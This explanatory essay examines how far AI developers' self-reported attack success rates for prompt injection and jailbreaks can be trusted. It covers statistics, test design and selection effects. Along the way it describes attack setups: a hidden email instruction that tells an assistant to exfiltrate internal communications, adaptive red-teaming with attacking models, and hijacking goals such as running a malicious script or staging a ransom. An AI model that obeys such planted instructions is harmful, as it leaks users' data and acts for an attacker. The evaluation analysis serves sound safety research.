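# The reliability of failure rates that AI developers report for their own models

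## What does a developer claim when it reports a lower attack success rate?

An attack success rate is the share of attacks on an AI model that a human or automated scorer judges successful. Developers of large language models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, publish these rates in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany new models. They often include an older model's rate for comparison and present a lower rate for the new model as evidence that it is harder to attack. In many cases, the developer also ran the test. For instance, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in-house.

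A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that a model reads while doing a task. In Anthropic's example, someone asks an AI assistant to summarise an email containing hidden text that tells the assistant to send all recent internal communications to an outsider. The attack succeeds if the assistant obeys. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is, because one planted text on a public webpage can affect any assistant that reads the page.

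In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who types a prompt that gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing the poisoned email.

Developers usually surround the model in an assistant like this one with safeguards, meaning filters, monitors and blocking systems. In many of its products, Anthropic runs "probes" that inspect incoming material and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. A stronger setting called auto mode adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. So the poisoned email might fail because the model ignored the hidden text, because a probe caught it, or because another safeguard stopped the outgoing message. An attack success rate for the model alone therefore measures something different from a rate for the whole product.

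A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, also has to decide whether the attack worked. For the email, a simple program might be enough, because it only has to check whether the messages went to the stranger. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because an answer can be partly useful to a criminal, or sound confident but be wrong.

### Five jobs behind one number

Every attack success rate depends on five pieces of work. Someone has to choose the scenarios (the inbox, the task and the harm the attacker intends), write the attacks, and run them against the model with particular settings and a particular number of tries. A person or program then scores the outcomes, and someone decides which results to publish and what to print next to them. Different organisations can do different parts of this work.

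In July 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well its models resist prompt injection while operating a web browser, and the system card identifies who did most of the work. Anthropic developed the test internally, using 129 simulated environments that it kept out of training. It chose environments in which the attack always reaches the model, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. Professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weak points, supplied the attacks, but Anthropic does not name their employer. Anthropic ran its models inside Claude Cowork, one of its own products, and allowed ten attempts in each environment. A program inside the environment checked whether the injection had succeeded. Anthropic then decided which results and details to include in the card.

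Anthropic was therefore solely responsible for the scenarios, for running the test and for publishing the results. It also supplied the judge, a program included in the test it had built. A program removes some discretion from scoring because it applies one rule to every attempt, whichever model is being tested, but someone had to write that rule and it could be wrong. "Professional red-teamer" could describe either an outside contractor or a salaried employee, so readers can't tell from the term how independent the attackers were.

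Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic ran its coding and computer-use tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. It also reported results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers, using attacks from participants in a red-teaming exercise. The benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian (2026) described for Gray Swan, in which 464 red-teamers launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model at least once. Earlier Anthropic cards had a further outside check, a live bug bounty in which participants attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card came out.

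When Anthropic launched an earlier version of its browser extension, it measured the attack success rate against an internal automated attacker, which tried and combined many injection techniques already known to work. The later test used human professionals as the attackers, but its result is also called an attack success rate.

Publication determines what most people hear about a result. The headline of The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was based on the attack success rate of zero that Anthropic recorded with auto mode switched on. The article itself also gave the higher rate for the model without that protection, and mentioned that an existing, smaller Anthropic model had done better.

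### The same result in several forms

Anthropic tested the models with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. With thinking on and no safeguards, 31.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. These rates are based on ten attempts in each of 129 environments, or 1,290 attempts per model, so roughly 406 attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 48 against Opus 5.

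Each of the two percentages is an absolute rate. Subtracting one from the other gives a fall of 27.8 percentage points. Dividing that fall by the starting rate gives the relative reduction:

(31.5 − 3.70) / 31.5 = 0.88, or 88%.

A developer can also report a robustness score, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. On this measure, Opus 4.8 scores 68.5% and Opus 5 scores 96.3%. All of these are correct descriptions of the same 2,580 attempts, but they leave different impressions. "Robustness rose from 68.5% to 96.3%" sounds like a good model becoming a very good one, while "we cut successful attacks by 88%" sounds like a problem nearly gone.

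A relative reduction doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. A fall from 10% to 1% is a 90% reduction, and so is a fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. An attacker who can send a thousand poisoned emails would still expect ten successes after the first reduction, but less than one after the second. Robustness scores make large relative differences look small near the top of the scale. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks minor, but it means a tenth as many attacks succeed.

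The rate also depends on what the developer counts. The figures so far are attempt-level rates, the share of all attempts that succeeded. Anthropic also published scenario-level rates, the share of environments in which at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. By this measure, Opus 4.8 failed in 81 of 129 environments (63%) and Opus 5 in 11 (8.5%). The relative reduction is 86%, nearly the same as at the attempt level, but Opus 5's scenario-level rate is more than twice its attempt-level rate.

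The 88% reduction comes from one comparison, Opus 4.8 against Opus 5 with thinking on, and other comparisons show a smaller improvement or none. With thinking off, the rate fell from 17.8% to 4.30%, a relative reduction of 76%. The reduction was larger with thinking on because Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack in that mode. Opus 5 did not improve on Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model that was already out. Sonnet 5's rate with thinking was 0.93%, about a quarter of Opus 5's. Anthropic reported all of these results in one table and noted in the text that Sonnet 5 remained its strongest model on the test.

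Anthropic is claiming that, in 129 environments it chose, a program counted successes in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Every environment contained an attack, the model always saw it, and the safeguards were off, so 3.70% is not the chance that a person browsing with Opus 5 will fall victim to an attack. The broader claim that Opus 5 is more robust to prompt injection may well be true, but it requires an inference from these results to attacks, products and attackers that were not in the test.

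### How OpenAI and Google put it

Anthropic mostly reports absolute rates without calculating the differences between them. When it compares its models with competitors' models, it sometimes uses multiples. On the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers had up to fifteen attempts, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5, and describes the OpenAI model as ten times as likely to be successfully attacked.

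OpenAI tends to report how often its models' defences hold rather than how often attacks succeed. It reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", a set OpenAI chose itself, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore failed to refuse 41% of requests and Astra 8.5%, a relative reduction of 79%. These failure rates can differ from attack success rates, because a model may go along with a request and still produce nothing of use to the attacker.

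For prompt injection, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relayed OpenAI's robustness scores for another of its models, GPT-6 Sol. The model scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive through outside content, as in the email example. The corresponding failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded a few hundred times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a gap in the same direction for the previous generation, with low success rates for attacks delivered directly in chat and higher ones for attacks that came through tools and external content.

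Developers sometimes claim an improvement without giving a number. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol and cites offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation. "Remediation" means that OpenAI also fixed weaknesses that the testing exposed. That is desirable, but it gives the programme two purposes, finding weaknesses to fix and providing evidence that few remain.

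Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how the company builds prompt injections, tries to make them as strong as it can, and measures their success rate over a varied set of conversation histories that the attacker has not seen. In one technique, an attacking model proposes injections and receives a score from the target system. Google therefore did the work itself, from creating the scenarios to scoring the attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) also reported that fine-tuning Gemini on injections from its own automated red-teaming system lowered the attack success rate.

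Google's historical attack success rates remained unusually high. SecurityWeek reported that in an email scenario one automated attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. The attack generates candidate injections, keeps the promising ones and repeats until one works. Google called Gemini 2.5 its most secure version yet, which is consistent with these figures, even though the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

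Converting one published result from each company into every form gives the following. The OpenAI rates are 100% minus the refusal rate.

| Test | Rate before | Rate after | Fall in points | Relative reduction | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser injection, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 27.8 | 88% | 68.5% to 96.3% |
| Cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 8.5% | 32.5 | 79% | 59% to 91.5% |
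| Email injection, Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 | 99.8% | 53.6% | 46.2 | 46% | 0.2% to 46.4% |

The three tests measure different things, so the rows can't be used to judge which company's models are safer. The ranking also depends on how the reduction is expressed: the Anthropic result comes first and the Google result last by relative reduction, but the order reverses if the reductions are measured in percentage points.

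In their more recent documents, developers still mostly run the tests whose results they report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on evaluating the severity and robustness of jailbreaks, with separate results for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological harm. The report has headings for independent external testing in its parts on dangerous capabilities but not in its part on jailbreak robustness. This suggests that Google did most of the robustness work itself, though this isn't certain from the headings alone. Anthropic still gives prompt injection its own section in the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the walk-through in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology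 safeguards. A difference between their jailbreak rates in those areas would therefore reflect the safeguards rather than the model.

### Why a stake matters when everyone is honest

A developer that reports its own attack success rate has a conflict of interest, because its judgement shapes a result in which it has a stake. A low rate helps to sell the product and to justify releasing it, and it reflects well on the people who spent months building the defences. The conflict would exist even if nobody at these companies had ever deliberately skewed a number.

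A developer can report too low a rate without being dishonest, because the five jobs involve many decisions with more than one defensible answer. In the browser test, Opus 5 failed in 11 of 129 environments, or 8.5%. Suppose, though nothing in Anthropic's card suggests that it happened, that a conscientious team investigates those 11 failures, as is normal, and finds three environments with a real defect, perhaps a page unlike anything on the actual web. After the team drops them, the scenario-level rate is 8 in 126, or 6.3%. Each deletion is correct, but the team has checked only the failures, where a correction is welcome because it lowers the rate. If defects are equally common in the other 118 environments, about 32 of those should be dropped too, which would return the rate to 8.5%.

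Developers benefit from reporting a low attack success rate, but they also need an accurate one, because a developer that underestimates the risk of prompt injection may ship a product that leaks its customers' mail. Some of Anthropic's choices in the browser test also raised the rate it reported. It selected environments in which the model always sees the attack, and it left the safeguards off. Only Anthropic could have run this comparison without help. Claude Cowork always runs with safeguards, so an outsider with an ordinary account could not have measured how the model performs there without them.

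Still, those are the choices Anthropic described. The test is internal, so a reader of the system card can check the arithmetic but not the 129 environments, the attacks or the scoring program.

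## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Anthropic's 88% reduction in successful browser attacks is the drop from 31.5% to 3.70%, a comparison that makes sense only if both rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when two attack success rates measure the same thing. They all work for Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, but most of the comparisons they criticise come from academic papers.

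They start with an example from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% of patients on the standard treatment. These figures describe the people in the trial, but a doctor who cares about other patients treats each one as an estimate of the survival rate in a much larger population. Statisticians call that underlying rate the estimand. If the researchers had counted survival at two years for the new drug and at three years for the standard treatment, they would have estimated different estimands, and recruiting more patients wouldn't have made the figures comparable.

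An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack reaches its goal. That probability depends on what counts as success, which goals attackers have, and conditions such as the number of tries and whether any safeguards are running. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate is a valid measurement of the probability it estimates.

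An attack success rate is less valid if some of the test requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests that another team had used to test jailbreaks, and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request is harmless but still raises a model's attack success rate. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibits. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's can also make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety.

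Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, and using the same test does not guarantee this. If a developer trains the new model on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing. Different tests can also give comparable rates. To compare toxic speech in English and French, a tester needs one definition of toxic speech but different questions in each language.

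Small changes to a test can affect the attack success rate more than switching models does. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran one well-known attack against one small Llama model under several reasonable set-ups, varying details such as the conversation template and the model's numerical precision. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, which contains the instructions a model receives before the user's request.

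Comparing scores across Anthropic's system cards can also mislead. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model refused 95.08% of malicious requests in a coding test. In the card for Opus 5, about two months later, Anthropic reported 89.42% for the same model on a test with the same name and the same number of prompts, and noted that updates to the evaluation make results vary from card to card. Opus 5 scored 89.00% in the newer card, less than half a percentage point below Opus 4.8. A reader who instead took each model's score from its own card would conclude that failures to refuse had more than doubled, from 4.9% to 11%.

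### Counting the best of 392 tries

The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues describe comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of jailbreaking a Llama 2 model. The established method, GCG, adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts it over 500 steps to make the model more likely to comply. Huang and colleagues then took a single response to the finished prompt. For their own method, they ran the request under 49 settings for how the model picks its words and collected eight responses under each, 392 in all. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was harmful.

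One paper reported a success rate of 0.89 for its method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that its method was more effective. But it counted its method as successful on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG had only one response per request.

The effect of extra tries is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

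1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a *p* = 1% chance of success and the attacker makes *k* = 392 attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^392, or about 2%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once about 98% of the time.

To see how much of the gap came from counting, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model's answers more random. They also repeated each of the plain harmful requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods 50 times against the smaller model, using a very random setting. This worked for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in that study had reached 88%, but with a different judge, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable either.

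The number of attempts also changes how large an improvement looks. Suppose a developer cuts the success rate of a single attempt from 10% to 1%, and attempts are independent:

| Attempts allowed | Old model | New model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 85% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 37% |
| 392 | almost 100% | 98% | 2% |

Every row describes the same two models. With few attempts, both success rates grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so the relative reduction barely changes. With many attempts, both rates approach 100% and the difference between them nearly disappears, even though each attempt is still only a tenth as likely to succeed against the new model.

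Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to keep single-trial and many-trial results separate, and to compare attacks at either the same budget or the same success rate. They also point out that extra tries give the judge more chances to make a mistake. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless responses as a successful attack.

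Real attempts are not independent, and the formula usually overstates how often repeated attempts succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave Gray Swan's results for an older Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, whereas the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. This is probably because the 4.7% average mixes scenarios in which the model is easy to fool with others in which it almost never fails. In an extreme case, a model could average 1% by always failing in one scenario out of a hundred and never failing in the rest. An attacker with 392 tries would then still break only 1% of the scenarios. The scenario-level rate therefore can't be worked out from the attempt-level rate alone, so a developer has to publish both.

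### Two answers from the Opus 5 coding test

Anthropic publishes both. In its coding test, it ran the models with and without thinking, and with and without its probes. For each configuration, Gray Swan's automated attacker Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts.

| Configuration | Successful attempts, Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Reduction | Scenarios broken (of 40) | Reduction |
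|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, no safeguards | 7.03% to 0.56% | 92% | 23 to 13 | 43% |
| No thinking, no safeguards | 17.44% to 0.41% | 98% | 38 to 8 | 79% |
| Thinking, probes on | 2.09% to 0.18% | 91% | 15 to 4 | 73% |
| No thinking, probes on | 4.11% to 0.18% | 96% | 26 to 4 | 85% |

With thinking on and no safeguards, Opus 5's attack success rate was 92% or 43% lower than Opus 4.8's, depending on what one counts. In the browser test, which used only ten attempts per environment, the two reductions were almost equal, at 88% and 86%.

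About 560 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 across 23 scenarios, or roughly one attempt in eight within those scenarios. About 45 succeeded against Opus 5 across 13 scenarios, or roughly one in 58. Opus 5 therefore failed in fewer scenarios, and it failed far less often within them. The attempt-level rate fell proportionally more because it reflects both improvements, while the scenario-level rate reflects only the drop from 23 scenarios to 13.

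The attempt-level rate is the relevant one for someone whose coding assistant occasionally reads a page that an attacker has poisoned to target any visitor. It also suits a company that runs many agents and wants to know how many will be successfully attacked. Nobody has shown that the test rates carry over to real use, but if they did, 100,000 attempts against each model would lead to about 7,000 successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and 560 on Opus 5.

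A bank or the maintainer of widely used software has more to fear from an attacker who keeps trying and needs to succeed only once. The scenario-level rate is closer to that situation and is much less reassuring, since with 200 tries the attacker still broke Opus 5 in about a third of the scenarios. Anthropic argues that its test is deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection with each try. That is a fair point, and it makes the 92% relevant to the bank as well, because an attacker who needs dozens of tries is easier to notice than one who needs eight, if someone is monitoring for attacks.

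Forty scenarios is also a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for the scenario-level rate runs from about 41% to 73% for Opus 4.8 and from about 19% to 49% for Opus 5. Because both models faced the same scenarios, the comparison depends on how many scenarios changed from broken to unbroken or the reverse, not on whether these intervals overlap. If ten improved and none got worse, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, but if 23 improved and 13 got worse, it would do so more than one time in ten. Anthropic's table gives only the totals, which are consistent with either case.

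### What zero successes can rule out

With auto mode on, none of the 1,290 browser attacks on Opus 5 with thinking succeeded. A true success rate of zero would produce that result, but so would a low one with a little luck. The standard way to allow for this is to find the highest true rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time. If the *n* attempts are independent, that rate satisfies

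(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 1,290 attempts, this 95% upper bound is about 0.23%. But if the ten attempts in an environment always succeed or fail together, they amount to one observation, so the test has only 129 observations and the upper bound rises to about 2.3%. In 10,000 encounters with similar attacks, these bounds correspond to at most about 23 and 230 successes, respectively.

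The results without safeguards suggest that the looser bound is more accurate. About 48 attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, all in 11 of the 129 environments. If they had been spread at random, they would have occurred in around 40. If successful attacks cluster as strongly with auto mode on, the nine extra attempts in each environment add little information. Auto mode might well change the pattern, but a test with no successful attacks can't show whether it does.

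Both bounds apply only to attacks and websites like those in the test. They account for chance variation in the sample, but not for new attack techniques or for websites unlike the 129 that Anthropic chose.

Opus 4.8 is a small example of how easily an attack success rate of zero can change. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reported from the May system card that, with safeguards on and thinking off, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in any of the 129 environments. In the July card, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded against the same model in one environment, with auto mode on and thinking off. The safeguards may have differed between the two tests, so the model itself may not have become weaker. One success against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5 is a 100% reduction, but it rests on a single attack. Anthropic doesn't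 advertise it as a 100% reduction, and in its computer-use test it dismissed a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts as indistinguishable from noise.

### When the developer's bias cancels out

Outsiders can't check how hard Anthropic's 129 environments are, but there is a good argument that this doesn't matter for a relative reduction. Suppose realistic attacks succeed 40% of the time against the old model and 4% against the new one, and the developer's weaker attacks succeed only a quarter as often. The developer would then report 10% and 1%. Both figures are a quarter of the true rate, but the reduction is still 90% because the same proportional error cancels out.

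In symbols, let *r* be a model's true rate and *c* the factor by which the test distorts it. The ratio that the developer reports is

(*c*_new × *r*_new) / (*c*_old × *r*_old),

and the distortion disappears if *c*_new equals *c*_old.

This is the best reason to trust a developer's relative figures more than its absolute ones. A developer that wants a low number may write easy scenarios or hire mediocre attackers, but if it runs both models through the same test, those choices lower both rates. The reader doesn't have to know how strong real attackers are, which is the hardest thing to find out. The same choices can still distort a fall measured in percentage points. In the example, the true fall is 36 points and the reported one is 9.

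Some evidence suggests that the ratio between two models' attack success rates can stay stable even when the rates themselves change. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported that 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in their public competition, compared with 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a seventeenfold difference. They then took 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model and ran them against every model. Both rates rose roughly fivefold, to 2.5% and 45%, but Gemini's was still about eighteen times Claude's. Other comparisons were less stable. Gemini had easily been the most vulnerable model in the competition, but in the rerun Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse, at 53% and 51%.

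The argument fails if the test distorts the two rates by different factors. Suppose the true rates are 20% and 10%, a reduction of half. If the test finds half of the successful attacks on the old model but only a tenth of those on the new one, the developer reports 10% and 1%, a 90% reduction. These are the same figures it would report if the true rates differed by 90% and the test had distorted both equally. This error could arise if an attacker has practised on the old model, or if the developer trains the new model against the kinds of attack in its own test.

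Some errors don't cancel in the ratio of two attack success rates, even when they are the same for both models. Failed attacks that a judge wrongly counts as successes add to each rate instead of multiplying it, so they make up a larger share of the lower rate. A factor that cancels when the rates count single attempts generally won't cancel when they count scenarios with at least one success in 200 tries, because the chance of at least one success doesn't rise in proportion to the chance of success on a single try.

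### Claude without safeguards, rivals as sold

Comparisons between companies are harder to justify, because a developer controls only one of the two tests. The attack success rates in two companies' system cards are almost impossible to compare. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against the connectors that link the model to outside services, whereas Anthropic let attackers adapt to its models on several kinds of task.

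The Gray Swan benchmark allows a much better comparison because Anthropic reports results for its own models and its competitors' on the same 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. With fifteen tries, the attack success rates were 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Opus 5, a tenfold difference. With a single try, they were 3.1% and 0.2%, about a fifteenfold difference. The ratio shrinks with more tries, as expected from the arithmetic of repeated attempts.

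But the two models were tested differently. Anthropic's results for Claude are for the model without additional safeguards. Its results for other companies' models come from their public endpoints, the connections through which paying customers reach a model, which may include safeguards. So the 2.0% estimate is for Claude alone, while the 20.0% estimate is for OpenAI's model together with any safeguards OpenAI applies.

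Safeguards vary widely in how much they change a rate. In the coding test, probes cut Opus 4.8's attempt-level rate with thinking to less than a third of what it had been. In the browser test, auto mode cut it from 31.5% to 0.08%, a factor of about 400. If OpenAI had similar safeguards running, Sol's rate without them would be higher than 20.0%, and the gap between the bare models would be wider than tenfold. That mismatch would work against Anthropic, so its claim that Opus 5 is the more robust model still holds. Anthropic made a similar point about an earlier comparison with rivals, calling Claude's results a lower bound on the robustness of the deployed systems. The tenfold figure is harder to defend, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which safeguards, if any, the 20.0% reflects.

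Attack success rates also depend on which models the attacks were developed against. Anthropic warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable with the others, because that model was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. This can put a model at a large disadvantage. In the earlier competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that at least half of the attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked on it again, while attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5 worked on Claude Opus 4.5 at most 5% of the time. They also gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, for research on robustness. A company that trains a model on those attacks could improve its result on the next benchmark without making it equally resistant to new attacks.

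*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish safety results from both before and after they add safeguards, since the two answer different questions. The paper is about dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of chemical weapons, but its argument also applies to prompt injection. A researcher who wants to know whether training has made models more resistant needs results without safeguards, while a company choosing between Claude and GPT needs results with them. Anthropic can't switch off OpenAI's safeguards, but it could have run the Gray Swan attacks against Claude with its own safeguards on, as it did in its coding, computer-use and browser tests. Customers could then have compared the two products as sold.

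## How does the choice of attacks shape the figure?

A comparison between two models can mislead even when both face the same scenarios, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Their failure rates also depend on how hard the people who wrote the attacks tried, and on which model they were working on when they found attacks that succeeded.

### Old attacks against a new model

The easiest way to test a model is with a static test set, a fixed list of attacks used on every model. These lists tend to contain known attacks, which developers have had time to defend against. A real attacker who sees a known attack fail will try something else. Adaptive attacks imitate this, because the attacker revises them based on how the model responds.

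CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* gives an early measurement of the difference. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and "agent hijacking" is its name for prompt injection against AI agents. CAISI published the results in January 2025, and they are for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. The test used AgentDojo, a public framework in which an agent comes across planted instructions while carrying out tasks in a simulated office workspace, travel service, Slack account or bank.

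The new Sonnet resisted the existing attacks much better than the previous version, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, so that an attack couldn't succeed just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

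The model had not changed. A developer that used only the existing attacks could have truthfully reported a large improvement over the previous version and an attack success rate of 11%. That rate is about a seventh of what a determined team could achieve.

The failure rate depends on the attacker's goals as well as the wording of the attacks. CAISI tested five goals and found an average success rate of 57%, but the rate varied widely by goal. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often. Getting it to steal files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand worked much less often. Adding more elaborate goals like this to the test would therefore lower the average without making the model any safer. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each goal, the average rose to 80%.

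Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives a more recent but less clean comparison. Its Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, while its coding, computer-use and browser tests use attackers who refine their methods. All the rates below are for models with thinking on and no safeguards. The first column gives the chance of at least one success within fifteen attempts, and the others give the share of individual attempts that succeed.

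| Model | Fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

A single attempt from the fixed list succeeded against Opus 4.8 only 0.5% of the time. The adaptive coding attacker succeeded 14 times as often per attempt, and the professional red-teamers in the browser test succeeded 63 times as often. The scenarios differ between the tests, so the whole gap can't be attributed to adaptation, unlike in CAISI's experiment, where the model and the environment stayed the same.

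The order of the models changes too. Sonnet 5 comes last of the four on the fixed attacks and first in the browser test. Mythos 5 looks about as robust as Opus 5 until the browser test, where it does almost as badly as Opus 4.8. The first column is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to browse the web.

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and outsiders who re-tested published defences with adaptive attacks got past them. Anthropic has retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's own prompt injection tests for a similar reason. When every recent model passes a test, readers can't tell from the score whether the models have become more robust or the attacks are just old.

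An attack can also be weak by accident. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling the invisible characters that mark spaces could cut the success rate of a standard jailbreaking method by 28%. They warn that such mistakes are very tedious to find. A failed attack looks the same whether the model resisted it or the attacker's software had a bug, and a team that has recorded a low attack success rate has less reason to look for bugs.

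### A 90% reduction between two equally robust models

A static test set can produce a very high failure rate for an old model and a low one for its successor, even if the successor is no better.

Reusing attacks developed against an old model can make a new model look more robust than the old one when it isn't. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks and each model is vulnerable to 100 of them, chosen independently at random. By chance, about 10 attacks work on both. The developer has spent months finding the 100 attacks that work on the old model, and now runs them against both models. The old model fails on all 100 and the new one on about 10. The measured attack success rate falls from 100% to about 10%, although an attacker with all 1,000 attacks would do equally well against either model.

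The result depends entirely on how the developer picks the attacks:

| Attacks in the test | Number | Old model's rate | New model's rate | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | none |
| Those that beat the old model | 100 | 100% | about 10% | 90% reduction |
| Those that beat the new model | 100 | about 10% | 100% | tenfold increase |
| Those that beat either | about 190 | about 53% | about 53% | none |
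| Those that beat an unrelated third model | 100 | about 10% | about 10% | none |

If the models' weaknesses are independent, the false reduction equals 100% minus the new model's true failure rate, so it grows as models get better. Two models that are each vulnerable to 1% of attacks would show a 99% reduction.

Real models are less independent than this, especially when the same company built both. If 60 of the 100 attacks that beat the old model also beat the new one, the false reduction is only 40%. Models also respond differently from one attempt to the next, so the old model won't fail every time. Dziemian and colleagues found a repeat rate of at least half for Claude and GPT models. At exactly half, the old model's failure rate would be 50% and the new model's 10%, which is still an 80% reduction.

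OpenAI built its static jailbreak test for Astra in a similar way. It told attacking models to jailbreak earlier GPT models and collected the resulting prompts into a fixed set. OpenAI says lower refusal rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "expected" because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. The refusal rates on cyber jailbreaks, 59% for Sol and 91.5% for Astra, may come from this set. If so, part of the improvement comes from how OpenAI made the test, but the two percentages don't show how much.

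In Anthropic's coding test, the 92% reduction in successful attempts from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may also depend on which models the attacker trained on. Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, learns by attacking what Anthropic calls "a previous set of models" in 40 scenarios, and Anthropic then uses it against the latest models in the same scenarios. Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models. If they included Opus 4.8, Shade had trained on Opus 4.8 but not on Opus 5, which explains part of the reduction. If they didn't, Shade had trained on neither model, and the comparison is much fairer.

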